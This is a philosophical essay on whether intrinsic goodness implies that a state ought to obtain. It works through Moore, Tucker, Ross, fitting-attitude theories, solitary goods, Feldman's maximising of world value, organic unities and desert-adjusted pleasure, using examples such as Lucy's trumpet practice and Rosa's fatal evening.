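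Mooreans have two replies about the pen. One is that the value belongs to a wider state that includes the pen's history, namely that *this pen was used to sign the Proclamation*. The other comes from Bradley, who suggests that philosophers use "intrinsic value" for two concepts, one covering what makes the world, a life or an outcome better and the other covering what people ought to treat with respect or care. The pen may deserve careful treatment, but Kagan still has to show that its mere existence makes the world better.

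Bradley's distinction also helps with an example from Darwall. We can value a woman for her own sake and still not think that she should go on living, if she faces a terrible decline from a terminal illness. Caring about her means wanting her to exist only if that is good for her. If "good in itself" covered people as well as states, this would be another counterexample to the principle. A Moorean can answer that she has the second kind of value, which does not imply that the world is better for containing her.

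But if Kagan is right that value as an end can vary with a thing's relations, the first premise is false of that kind of value, though this does not save the principle. Suppose a fire breaks out in the museum and a guard can save either the pen or a trapped visitor. The pen is still valuable for its history, but its survival ought not to obtain if that means the visitor dies. The argument therefore requires only that value as an end does not change every time a change in the circumstances affects what ought to obtain.

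The same is true of the view, which Korsgaard attributes to Kant, that happiness is good only in a person with a good will. This makes the value of happiness depend on something besides the happiness itself. But Lucy may have an excellent will. She sings because she does not know that anyone can hear, and she would be horrified to find out.

Jonathan Dancy's view is a more serious threat. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, Dancy thinks that features of other objects can affect whether a thing's intrinsic features give it value. Someone who agreed could say that the neighbours' misery stops Lucy's happiness from being good. But to save the principle, they would have to say the same about every good state with sufficiently bad effects. A state's value as an end would then depend on its usefulness, and the distinction between ends and means would lose much of its point.

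They would also have to explain the second example. If Lucy's moderate pleasure stopped being good whenever she could have been overjoyed, she would lose nothing good by feeling nothing instead. But moderate pleasure is plainly better than feeling nothing, even when she could have been overjoyed.

### "For its own sake"

The second premise is easy to support with examples. If we put thick walls round Lucy's flat and change nothing else, her happiness ought to obtain. A Moorean can still deny that the "ought" in Moore's principle varies with such changes, because Moore meant what ought to exist *for its own sake*, which does not depend on effects or alternatives. On this reading, Lucy's happiness ought to exist for its own sake even in the noisy building, although it ought not to exist, all things considered.

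This reply is fair to Moore, since the examples refute only the wording of section 13, which Tucker follows and which lacks the qualification. Whether the qualified principle is worth holding depends on what the added words mean.

In ordinary English, "for its own sake" gives the reason for an "ought", and the "ought" still holds. If you ought to visit your uncle for his own sake, not for his money, then you ought to visit him. On this reading, the amended principle still implies that Lucy's happiness ought to exist, so the examples refute it too.

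A Moorean therefore has to use "ought to exist for its own sake" in a special sense. If it just means "is good in itself", the principle has no counterexamples but is empty. If it means "ought to exist if nothing else did", it restates Moore's isolation test, which Lucy's happiness passes because the test leaves out her neighbours. Her moderate pleasure is harder to classify even on this reading, because a universe that contained only that pleasure would be better than an empty one but worse than one that contained only her joy.

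The phrase might also mean that there is something in favour of the state's existing, which its effects or a better alternative can outweigh. This claim is substantial and may well be true. It is close to a repair Tucker considers, that good states prima facie ought to obtain. Anyone who reads the phrase this way also accepts the critics' main point, that a state can be good in itself and still ought not to obtain, all things considered.

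So the reply protects Moore from the charge of an obvious mistake, but it does not help anyone infer what ought to happen from a list of things that are good in themselves. That inference requires an "ought" that distinguishes between states that cannot all obtain, and one that applies equally to Lucy's joy and to her being only moderately pleased does not.

### Bad states that ought to obtain

There are also possible examples in the other direction, where a state is bad in itself but ought to obtain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates concludes in the *Protagoras* that pain is bad as such, whatever its consequences. Yet if a patient will die without an operation and there is no anaesthetic, many people would say that the operation ought to happen and that the pain is part of what ought to happen. If they are right, the companion principle that whatever is bad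 in itself ought not to obtain is false.

A defender might accept only the first half of that judgement. The operation ought to take place, but the pain does not help to cure the patient, and the surgeon would gladly avoid it. To infer that the pain ought to obtain, we must assume that whatever an obligatory or desirable state requires ought to obtain too. That assumption leads to what logicians call the Good Samaritan paradox. A passer-by ought to help a man whom robbers have injured, and can do so only if the man is injured, but it does not follow that the man ought to be injured.

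The example is stronger if the pain itself does something useful. Before the operation, a doctor presses on the patient's abdomen to find out where it hurts. If the patient feels nothing, the doctor may miss the appendicitis and send the patient home to die. The pain is bad in itself but good as a means, because the pain, and not just the examination, saves the patient's life.

This example does not affect Tucker's conditional, which concerns only good states. It does count against Moore's claim that "good" and "ought to exist" name one property, unless he again adds "for its own sake". The pain ought to exist for the sake of the patient's life, but nobody thinks it ought to exist for its own sake. With that qualification, Moore can accept the example, but he must then admit that some things ought to exist even though they are not good in themselves.

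Someone could still give the reply about ideals again, that the patient ought to have been diagnosed and cured painlessly, so the pain was never part of what ought to be. Anyone who rejects that reply for the patient because no painless test was available should also reject it for Lucy, because only thin walls separate her neighbours from her singing.

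## Weaker links between goodness and ought

If some good states ought not to obtain, a follower of Moore can still look for a weaker kind of ought that applies to every good state, however much harm it does. A good state might have a claim to obtain that other things can outweigh. People might have a reason to bring it about. Or it might be something that people ought to value for its own sake.

A case with terrible effects tests the link between goodness and ought. Rosa, a nurse, spends an evening with her oldest friend, whom she has not seen for twenty years, and they enjoy it enormously. Neither knows that the friend has an infection. Rosa carries it to work the next morning, and thirty of her patients die. Few people would deny that the friends' enjoying the evening together was good in itself, but few would say that it ought to have obtained.

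### A prima facie ought-to-be

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The person should break it. Ross thinks the promise still counts, but that relieving distress is "more of a duty". He calls both keeping the promise and relieving distress prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it belongs to a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it belonged to no other morally significant kind. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to.

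Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty" because such a duty is not strictly a duty, and because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be mistaken. He meant an objective fact about one element of a situation, whereas a duty proper arises from the situation's whole nature.

Tucker considers extending this idea from acts to states, so that whatever is intrinsically good prima facie ought to obtain. Rosa's evening then prima facie ought to obtain because it is good, but also prima facie ought not to obtain because it leads to thirty deaths. The deaths weigh far more, so all things considered the evening ought not to obtain.

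The amended principle also avoids the contradiction that arose when good states exclude each other, such as Lucy's being overjoyed and her being only moderately pleased. Someone who has made two promises that she cannot both keep has two prima facie duties, but nobody infers that she has a duty to do the impossible. Similarly, both of Lucy's states can have a claim to obtain, and the stronger claim takes precedence. The principle still distinguishes intrinsic goodness from the validity of arguments, since a valid argument has no claim to exist just because it is valid.

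Tucker nevertheless finds the notion of a prima facie ought-to-be "obscure". Tucker says little about why, but one possible reason is that prima facie duties are easiest to understand when someone is deciding what to do. Ross describes a person who studies the situation until one duty seems more pressing than the others. A person who rightly breaks a promise also usually owes an apology. But when a good state rightly fails to obtain, there may be no one who had to decide and no one who is owed anything.

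This complaint is not decisive. Anyone who understands "there ought to be no childhood disease" and how one consideration can outweigh another seems able to understand a prima facie ought-to-be. A more serious worry is that "prima facie ought to obtain", like "ought to exist for its own sake", may just mean "is good in itself". A defender can answer that the phrase adds the claim that goodness always counts in favour of a state's obtaining. That claim could be false. For example, if what ought to obtain depended only on whether people's rights were respected, the pleasantness of Rosa's evening would not count.

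A Moorean could say that good states prima facie ought to be, and that we have a prima facie obligation to bring them about when we can. In a footnote, Tucker admits that this defence is "plausible enough" and objects only that it gives us "little understanding". Tucker invites readers who do not share this worry to use this version instead of the one based on reasons.

### A reason to bring it about

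Ross himself connected goodness to what people ought to do. He thought it self-evident that if some things are intrinsically good, it is prima facie a duty to bring them into existence, and to bring as much of them into existence as possible. Tucker's preferred proposal is similar but starts from reasons. It builds on a remark by Robert Audi, who thinks it would be "at best inexplicable" to grant that pleasure is intrinsically good but deny that there is any reason to seek or promote it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

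1. If something is intrinsically good, we have an intrinsic reason to value it, which is a reason that comes from what the thing is like in itself.
2. Valuing something involves acting in certain ways as well as having certain attitudes, as T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit have both noted.
3. Only states of affairs are intrinsically good, and the way to act in favour of a state of affairs is to bring it about.
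4. So if a state is intrinsically good, we have an intrinsic reason to bring it about, if we can.
5. This reason gives us a pro tanto obligation to bring it about, meaning an obligation that other considerations can defeat.

On this proposal, Rosa had a reason to spend the evening with her friend and a much stronger reason not to, although she could not have known about the stronger one. Tucker accepts that people also have reasons that do not come from intrinsic value, and so does not claim to have established Moore's view that duty is whatever produces the most good. Rowland describes the temptation to think that all our reasons for action derive from value in *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*. Tucker's argument requires only that value always provides some reason.

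The proposal implies that when Lucy is overjoyed, we have some reason to make her only moderately pleased, since that state is good too. Tucker accepts this and says only that we do not have *most* reason to do it. The implication sounds strange, perhaps because we are comparing moderate pleasure with joy. If Lucy were bored, nobody would find it strange to count her moderate pleasure as a reason to cheer her up, and a reason need not disappear when there is a stronger one.

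The step from a reason to an obligation is harder to accept. If Rosa would enjoy a peach, she has a reason to eat it, but it sounds wrong to say that she has even a weak obligation to. Ross, who noticed this difficulty, thought it clear that we recognise a duty to give other people pleasure, but much less clear that we recognise a duty to give it to ourselves. Part of his explanation was that we want our own pleasure so much that we never ask whether we have a duty to pursue it. If that were the whole explanation, Rosa might have an obligation she has no occasion to notice. Anyone who doubts that she has one can stop at step 4, which still connects goodness with reasons for action.

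The words "if we can" also limit what the argument achieves. Nobody can now bring about a twelfth-century shepherd's happiness, so the only reason left is the one in step 1, to value it. Some philosophers think this connection between goodness and reasons to value is the basic one, and that it explains what goodness is.

### Attitudes that fit their objects

According to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, a thing is good when it is correct to love it. A. C. Ewing, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, wrote instead of fitting attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that an attitude fits its object when the object merits it. For example, an admirable person merits admiration even if nobody admires her. On a fitting-attitude theory, something is intrinsically good because it is fitting to value it for its own sake.

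Chisholm reached a view of this kind by revising Moore's isolation test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first proposed, roughly, that a state is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness in the world. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed that the details did not work, so Chisholm appealed instead to the attitude that would be fitting if someone contemplated the state without reference to its circumstances or consequences. This version also avoids an objection that Tucker quotes from Michael Zimmerman, that a world containing nothing but pleasure is impossible because pleasure needs someone to feel it. We can attend only to the pleasure even if it could not exist alone.

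It is fitting to be glad of the friends' evening when we consider it in this way, and to be appalled when we consider it together with the thirty deaths. These attitudes do not conflict, because they have different objects. Rosa herself might always be glad of what the evening was like and also wish that it had never happened.

Scanlon developed an influential version of the theory that uses reasons in place of fittingness. On his account, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. If a resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is a reason to visit it, and its goodness is not a further reason. The account is called "buck-passing" because it passes the job of providing reasons from a thing's goodness to the properties that make it good. In Tucker's argument about reasons, by contrast, a thing's goodness gives us reason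 to value it.

### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, but it is still worthless. So if being valuable just means being something people have reason to value, the mud would wrongly count as valuable. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, because the threat is a reason to value the mud but does not make the mud any better.

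A similar problem arises without demons. The thirty deaths are a very strong reason not to want Rosa's evening to happen. If "good" means "such that we have sufficient reason to want it", and every reason counts, her evening was not good. What is good would then match what ought to obtain all things considered, and we could no longer say that the evening was good in itself but ought not to have obtained. A fitting-attitude theorist who wants to say this must have a principled way to exclude reasons that come from a state's effects.

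Some philosophers, including Parfit, deny that the demon's threat is a reason to value the mud. They say it is only a reason to *want* to value it, or to make yourself value it if you can. One explanation is that a fact can be a reason for a response only if someone could respond for that reason, and nobody can value mud because of a threat. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample adapted from Mark Schroeder. Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him. If a surprise party is waiting for him next door, he seems to have a reason to want to go there. Yet he cannot want to go for that reason, since learning about the party would spoil the surprise.

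Other philosophers accept that the threat is a reason and try to explain what makes it the wrong kind of reason. An early suggestion was that the right kind are facts about the attitude's object, while the wrong kind are facts about the attitude itself, such as the fact that having it will save your life. This fails if the demon threatens to kill you unless you admire *him*, because the threat is a fact about the demon but doesn't make him admirable.

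Parfit's version counts only reasons that come from a thing's intrinsic properties. Tucker (2020), in *Moore, Brentano, and Scanlon*, notes that this handles the mud case, since the demon's threat is extrinsic to the mud. It also gives the right result for Rosa, because the deaths are extrinsic to the evening. It less clearly handles a demon who demands admiration for himself, since his determination to kill you may well be intrinsic to him.

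In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way argue that the theory should treat fittingness as basic rather than define it in terms of reasons. The threat may make it sensible to value the mud, but the mud still does not merit being valued. Many philosophers share this judgement, and it seems the most promising reply. Critics answer that they do not understand "fitting" without an explanation, or that the explanation will have to mention reasons. For a state with effects, fittingness also needs Chisholm's restriction. It may be fitting to be horrified by the evening *as the start of an epidemic*, so we have to contemplate the evening without that description to find its intrinsic value.

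### Goods that nobody is there to value

In *No Good Fit*, Bykvist (2009) raised the opposite difficulty, that some things might be good even though no favourable attitude towards them is fitting. His examples, which philosophers call solitary goods, are states that rule out the existence of anyone who could value them. In one, there are happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. If happiness is good, this state seems good too.

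Orsi, in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, sets out how the examples work against different attitudes:

- If favouring a state means intentionally bringing it about, nobody could favour this one, because anyone who brought it about would be an agent.
- If it means being disposed to choose the state, the attitude is possible but doesn't seem fitting, since nobody can bring the state about.
- If it means taking pleasure in something one believes to be so, Bykvist changes the example to happy egrets and no past, present or future *believers*. Anyone who believed that this state obtained would thereby make the belief false.

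Orsi replies that some attitudes require neither that a state obtains nor that anyone believes it does. People take pleasure in fictional events, and readers of Bykvist's example can be pleased by the thought of the egrets. The person contemplating a state need not belong to the same possible world as the state. Orsi says the same about Jonathan Dancy's example of someone without friends or relatives who dies suddenly, too far away for anyone to help or know. It is fitting for us to be distressed when we think about such a death, even though nobody in that person's world can respond.

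Another reply is that a thing is good if valuing it *would* be fitting were anyone there to do so. Orsi thinks this changes the example, because adding someone who knows about the lonely death makes it less lonely. Andrew Reisner also describes cases in which a thing is good only as long as nobody in its world values it. Hurtig (2019) presses a stronger version of Bykvist's objection, arguing that fitting-attitude theorists still need to explain how someone could counterfactually favour actual value.

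Solitary goods are also a problem for Tucker's proposal to replace the prima facie ought-to-be with reasons for action. No one could have a reason to bring about a world with egrets but no agents, so Tucker's argument does not connect that world's goodness with anything anyone should do. The prima facie ought-to-be, which Tucker finds obscure, covers this case because it does not refer to an agent.

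Even if the egrets merit contemplative pleasure, a further problem concerns *how much* favour a state merits. Bykvist points out that it seems fitting to be more distressed by yesterday's 100 actual deaths than by 101 merely possible ones, although the second state is worse. Similarly, a parent may fittingly be more pleased by her own child's happiness than by a stranger's equal happiness. Orsi proposes asking what would be fitting if we treated certain facts as irrelevant, though without having to forget them, including who we are, what time it is and which world is actual. This would let degrees of fitting favour match degrees of value, but only if we can say which facts to ignore without first knowing how good the states are.

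### Which explains which

Moore thought that intrinsic goodness was indefinable, and Tucker's 2020 article defends him against recent fitting-attitude theorists. Tucker can accept that a state is good exactly when its intrinsic properties give us reason to value it. But Moore's defenders think we have reason to value good things *because* they are good, while fitting-attitude theorists think things are good because we have reason to value them.

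Scanlon's main objection to the Moorean order is that it counts reasons twice. If a resort is pleasant and therefore good, its pleasantness and its goodness seem to give us two reasons to visit. Tucker thinks a Moorean can't answer this by saying that only the goodness is a reason. If the resort is good because it is pleasant, and we have reason to value it because it is good, then we have reason to value it because it is pleasant.

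In the 2017 version of the defence, Tucker therefore allows both reasons but treats the one from pleasantness as derivative. The resort's pleasantness gives us a reason only by making the resort good, so when we add up our reasons, we count only the goodness. Parfit had instead treated goodness as the derivative reason. Tucker objects that, on Parfit's view, this would mean that we have reason to value something because we have reason to value it. This objection may be too quick, since Parfit could say that the derivative reason is different from the one it depends on, in which case no reason explains itself.

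Daniel Jacobson suggests that fitting-attitude theories can explain what pleasure, beauty, friendship and knowledge have in common, namely that we have reason to value them all. Tucker replies that, by these theories' own definition, this only repeats that they are all good. Mooreans also lack a complete explanation, because they can say why we have reason to value all these things but not what makes them alike apart from their goodness.

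The fitting-attitude order also faces objections. The twentieth-century philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that if we ask why it is fitting to value something for its own sake, the natural answer is that it is good. Ewing replied that the thing's other properties, such as its pleasantness, explain both why it is good and why it is fitting to value it. *The New Explanatory Objection Against the Fitting Attitude Account of Value* (Orsi and Garcia 2022) discusses a newer objection, that the nature of an attitude helps explain when it is fitting but does not always help explain why its object is good.

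Rosa's evening may have been good because it merited gladness, or it may have merited gladness because it was good. On either view, the thirty deaths do not change what the evening was like in itself, and they are still the reason it ought not to have obtained.

### What a score for intrinsic value records

Suppose an objective gives the friends' evening a score of 10 for its intrinsic value. That number might measure the strength of the evening's claim to obtain, the strength of a reason to bring it about, or how much gladness it merits when someone contemplates it as such. In each case, the score can be accurate even if the evening ought not to obtain, because the score reflects only one consideration. Someone who always chooses whatever has the highest score treats that consideration as decisive.

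Blanshard, in *‘Good’, ‘Right’, ‘Ought’, ‘Bad’*, writes that a value may affect a decision about right and wrong "by being thrown into the scale". To reach a verdict, we also have to weigh everything else that matters. Blanshard held that a right act tends to bring about at least as much good as any alternative, so for him this means all the other good and bad the act would produce. Ross also includes promises and other considerations that are not amounts of good.

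An end-state objective that scores only the state a year later leaves out the thirty deaths. That state, with new patients in the beds and the friends close again, may still merit gladness when considered by itself.

Adding the deaths to the score would correct this, but a theory of fitting attitudes covers only which states merit gladness or sorrow, and how much. To conclude that we ought to choose what scores highest, we also need a principle connecting what it is fitting to favour with what we ought to bring about, and that principle must be defended separately.

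## Maximising the value of the whole course of events

Maximisers hold that people ought to choose the course of events that contains the most intrinsic value. They think the counterexamples to Moore arise only when someone scores a single state and ignores what comes with it. Lucy's happiness in the noisy building is good, but the misery of forty sleepless people is a greater evil. A score that covers both is negative, so anyone who follows it would reject her happiness if a quiet night were available. A maximiser can therefore agree with Tucker that some good states ought not to obtain, but deny that this is an objection to maximising value.

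### Ranking worlds instead of acts

Fred Feldman worked out this answer in *Doing the Best We Can*, the 1986 book that Tucker cites for the objection to Moore. A possible world is a complete way for things to go, from the distant past to the distant future. It is accessible to an agent if she can still act so that everything goes as it does in that world. Roughly, Feldman holds that a person ought to do something if she does it in all the best worlds accessible to her. If two worlds tie for best, and she spends the evening reading in one and walking in the other, she has a duty to read or walk, but no duty to do either one in particular. Sometimes no accessible world is best, because there is always a better one. In a more careful version, therefore, she ought to do something if she does it in some accessible world that is better than every accessible world in which she doesn't.

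This way of ranking acts avoids a contradiction that Hector-Neri Castañeda found in act-by-act utilitarianism in 1968. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* sets out the two principles behind the contradiction, given as the first two steps below. Suppose a doctor has two drugs that will cure a patient only if she gives both.

1. An act is obligatory exactly when it will bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative.
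2. Anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.
3. Giving both drugs has the best results, so the doctor ought to give both.
4. By step 2, she ought to give the first drug, and she ought to give the second.
5. By step 1, giving the first drug then has better results than giving the second, and giving the second has better results than giving the first, which is impossible.

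On Feldman's theory, the doctor gives both drugs in every best world, so giving the first and giving the second are each obligatory, and nobody has to work out which does more good by itself. Feldman (1975) had already proposed the idea in *World Utilitarianism*. A review of his later essays, The Philosophers' Magazine's *Utilitarianism, Hedonism and Desert, by Fred Feldman (Cambridge)*, restates it as advice to find a life still open to you that leads to the best outcome and do what you would do in that life.

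We can treat states the same way, by asking whether Lucy is happy in the best worlds that somebody can still bring about, instead of whether her happiness, taken alone, ought to exist.

### Three courses for Lucy

The manager of Lucy's building has to decide when she may practise the trumpet before a concert. In course A, he lets her practise at night. Her neighbours lie awake for three weeks, but they have caught up on their sleep by the day of the concert, and Lucy plays superbly and is overjoyed. In course B, she practises in the afternoons, when everyone is out, plays decently and is mildly pleased. In course C, he refuses to let her practise, and she feels nothing in particular. The numbers are invented, and for now we can suppose that they can be added together.

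| | Neighbours' earlier misery | Lucy's state on the last day | Final state of everyone | Whole course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: practice at night | −30 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| B: practice in the afternoon | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: no practice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager scores only Lucy's state, he picks A. He also picks A if he scores the final state of everyone in the building, because by then nobody is miserable and only Lucy's joy counts. Yet A is the worst of the three courses, worse even than the one in which nothing good happens.

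Scoring only Lucy leaves out other people, while scoring only the final state leaves out everything that happened before it. The manager could score every remaining hour of Lucy's life and still miss the neighbours. Counting more people would not fix the second omission, because the final state already includes all the neighbours, rested and cheerful. It would still favour A by 10 to 4 if their misery from sleeping badly had been −3,000 instead of −30.

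If he scores the whole course of events, he picks B, which scores 4, while C scores 0 and A scores −20. Lucy's joy is worth 6 more than her mild pleasure, so it could justify any amount of misery below 6. A would then be better than B if the neighbours' misery were that small, as it might be if the practising woke one person for a minute. If thick walls reduced the misery to nothing, A would score 10, and her mild pleasure would be the good state that ought not to obtain.

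Her joy is worth 10 and her mild pleasure is worth 4 throughout these changes. The maximiser can therefore accept both premises of the argument against Moore, that a state's intrinsic value stays the same and that whether it ought to obtain varies. The maximiser can explain the variation by what accompanies the state and what the alternatives are.

Strictly, the manager should compare whole worlds, not just these few weeks. But the past, including Lucy's childhood and the Roman Empire, is the same in all three worlds. If values add, it contributes the same amount to each total, so he can ignore it.

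### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

In sections 18 to 22 of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore argues that the value of a whole may bear "no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. A beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to have much value either, since people are conscious of many dull things without anything very good resulting. But Moore thinks that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, far more than its two parts have when added together.

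Moore also distinguishes being part of a good thing from being a means to it. Suppose a woman takes a bus to a gallery and enjoys a painting. The bus is only a means, because her enjoyment would have been just as good if she had got there by magic. Her consciousness of the painting is part of the good thing, which would not exist without it. This does not show that the consciousness is valuable by itself. Moore says that inferring a part's value from the value of the whole would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two. He holds that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it.

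It can be far more desirable for a thing to exist in one setting than in another, even if its own value is the same in both and it is not a means to anything better in either. This gives maximisers another explanation of how a good state can be one that ought not to obtain. The state may have bad effects or exclude something better, but it may also make the whole it belongs to worse.

Pleasure taken in another's pain is the standard example. Suppose a hidden camera films the sleepless neighbours, and ten strangers each get 4 units of pleasure from watching them toss and turn. Course A now adds up to 10 − 30 + 40, or 20, and beats course B. A manager who only adds pleasures and pains will therefore let Lucy practise at night *because* the strangers are cruel. Hurka describes a similar objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad.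 Hedonism implies that a situation is better if a torturer enjoys his victim's pain than if he is indifferent to it.

Moore argues in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that greater delight in the same amount of pain makes things worse, and that cruelty is just as odious when the pain is purely imaginary. This answers the objection that what we dislike is the pain, and that the pleasure is still a small improvement. Moore also thought that a universe consisting only of minds absorbed in cruelty would be far worse than no universe at all.

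Roderick Chisholm said that in such cases the whole *defeats* the value of a part. Zimmerman (2015) explains in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* that Chisholm contrasted defeat with outweighing. In the original course A, the neighbours' misery outweighs Lucy's joy. Her joy still helps, since without it the total would fall from −20 to −30. The strangers' pleasure does not seem to help at all, and most people would think it better if they watched without enjoying it.

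Defeat comes in degrees. If John is pleased at Mary's pain, the whole may be good but less good than his pleasure alone, or not good at all, or bad. Zimmerman illustrates this with invented numbers, giving John's being pleased a value of 5 and his being pleased at Mary's pain a value of −10. In Moore's terms, the combination then has a value of −15 "as a whole", which is what it contributes beyond its parts, and −10 "on the whole", which includes the 5.

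The badness of a part can be defeated too. Compassion is painful, but many philosophers think that when someone suffers, the situation is better if a friend feels compassion for them than if the friend feels nothing. Moore used this idea to defend retributive punishment. He held that adding pain to a cruel state of mind makes the combination better as a whole, although too intense a pain may still make it worse on the whole.

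Zimmerman doubts that we need organic wholes to explain any of this. When John gloats, Zimmerman sees no good at all, not even a small one that the gloating has spoiled. He proposes that John's being pleased, with nothing said about what pleases him, is neither good, bad nor neutral, because the state is specified too thinly to have a value. We may think it good because we confuse it with John's being *just* pleased, that is, pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Noah Lemos objects that we should surely prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being pained, even under such thin descriptions. Zimmerman replies that we should, but only for the sake of the fuller states they belong to.

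Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman because he grants that its pain may really be bad. He suggests that the appropriateness of the feeling is a further part of the situation and is good enough to balance the pain, but he admits he has no argument that the values work out this way.

This dispute makes little difference to a maximiser. Zimmerman concedes that the two sides typically agree about how good the wholes are, which is all someone choosing between courses needs to know. On either view, the manager cannot find the value of a course just by adding up the pleasures and pains in it. He may also have to stop ignoring the past that the three courses share. If Lucy's joy after years of failure forms a better whole than the same joy after a life of easy success, he needs to know about her past before he can assign a value to her concert.

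### Which states to count

Even someone who rejects organic wholes cannot calculate the value of a course of events by adding the values of *all* its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a whole made up of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so its value should be 60. But the three pairs of goods are also parts of the whole, and they are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding them too would give 180.

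Extra detail causes the same trouble. Suppose John gloats while sitting and smoking a cigar. His gloating is one state, his gloating while sitting is another, and his gloating while sitting and smoking is a third. If each is worth −10, adding them gives −30, although the gloating is the only bad thing that happened.

Feldman's solution is to add up only *basic* intrinsic values. Gilbert Harman introduced the general idea in 1967 that some states have value in the first instance and others have it only because they contain those states. John's gloating is basic, while his gloating with a cigar is bad only because it includes the gloating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman holds that a state with basic value must have it to a definite degree, and that no organic whole can defeat that value. He claims that adding basic values gives the value of whole worlds, which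 is what his theory of obligation requires, but he doesn't claim that it gives the value of every state. It is unclear, for instance, how it could give the value of the state that either John is pleased or Jane is displeased.

Hedonists need this distinction for another reason. In *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine considers a hedonist who says that the only good states are those that attribute pleasure, and nothing else, to someone. Lives and worlds contain much besides pleasure, so this implies that no life or world is good, and the hedonist cannot consistently rank worlds by their goodness. The hedonist should say instead that only states of pleasure have *basic* value, and that lives and worlds are good because of the pleasure they contain.

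Feldman's condition about defeat lets him account for cruelty while still treating a world's value as a sum. If John's gloating is bad, the basic state is his being pleased at Mary's pain, and his being pleased is not counted separately. We can treat any supposed organic whole as a single basic state in this way, but if we do this too often, the claim that a world's value is a sum becomes empty. Zimmerman describes the extreme case, a theory on which nothing smaller than the entire world has value. The world's value would still be the sum of its basic values, but the sum would have only one term, and we could not work out how good a world is by looking at what it contains.

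### Adjusting pleasure for desert

Different distributions can also have the same total. *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (Skelton, 2019) gives an example in which three people have either 6 units of happiness each or 14, 2 and 2. Both distributions add up to 18. Henry Sidgwick thought the equal one better, but used equality only to choose between outcomes with apparently equal totals. If the 14 were a 15, he would favour the unequal distribution.

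In *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) introduces a 1995 paper with a starker case. The Haves have always enjoyed great pleasure from goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have struggled and suffered all their lives but are decent to everyone. You have extra goods to give to one of the groups, and either choice will produce the same amount of pleasure. A maximiser who counts only pleasure has no reason to prefer the Have Nots.

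Feldman changes the theory of value but keeps the rule that people ought to choose the best world. On the new theory, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its amount and on how much of it the recipient deserves. According to the principles Arrhenius quotes in *Desert as Fit*, positive desert makes pleasure better and pain worse, while negative desert makes pleasure less good and pain less bad. If the extra goods would produce 10 units of pleasure, we might value that pleasure at 20 for the Have Nots and 5 for the Haves. You then ought to give the goods to the Have Nots, because doing so produces the better world.

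This seems to conflict with the Moorean view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, since what a person deserves depends largely on the past. Feldman avoids the conflict by giving basic value to a compound state, a person's feeling a certain amount of pleasure *and* deserving a certain amount, so that desert is part of the state that has the value. In *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), Hurka also treats claims about desert as giving value to combinations of states, in addition to the values of the states combined.

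Feldman's numbers are harder to defend. He says that a life is worth 2 if someone deserves one unit of pleasure and receives it, but −49 if someone deserves 100 units and receives only one. The pleasure is the same in both cases and the desert is greater in the second, so by Feldman's principles the second life should be worth more. In *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009), Ingmar Persson finds that Feldman mixes several ideas, including that value depends on how much a person deserves and that it depends on how closely the pleasure fits what the person deserves. Persson thinks that neither idea works, even when the two are combined.

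Arrhenius tries to rescue the idea of fit by adding two amounts, one for the pleasure and one for the fit. The life worth −49 then gets 1 for its pleasure and −50 for the mismatch. If a person deserves 3 units of pleasure, receiving 4 fits as well as receiving 2, but 4 is better because it contains more pleasure.

Separating the amounts also answers an objection from Hurka. Hurka argues that Feldman makes deserved punishment purely good, so that we ought to be simply pleased by it, when we should also be pained that someone is suffering. Arrhenius doesn't think the objection is decisive even against Feldman's own version, because we can regret that the punishment is bad *for* the person while thinking that it makes the world better.

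The Philosophers' Magazine complains more generally that Feldman "panders too much to common-sense morality". Suppose a thief greatly enjoys a painting he has stolen. On Feldman's theory, the theft makes him less deserving, so his pleasure counts for less and cannot justify the theft. Jeremy Bentham had instead argued that theft is wrong because of the owner's loss and the fear that stealing spreads. If the thief's pleasure counts for less because stealing is wrong, and stealing is wrong because his pleasure counts for less, the explanation is circular. A maximiser could escape any counterexample this way, by lowering the value of whichever outcome the theory wrongly favoured.

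A defender can reply that desert seems to affect value even when nobody acts. Ross thought it better that a good person be happy and a bad person unhappy than the other way round. Suppose the weather determines which of them gets a good harvest. Most people would still prefer that the good person get it, and they cannot have reached this view by first deciding that some act was wrong.

Arrhenius lists several factors that determine desert on Feldman's account. Some of them, such as how much pleasure a person has already had and how hard they have tried, also don't depend on a verdict about the act in question. This is a good defence of the adjustment for the Haves and Have Nots, but a weaker one for the thief, because the list also includes rights and legitimate claims. We need to know that the painting belonged to someone else before we can say that he doesn't deserve to enjoy it.

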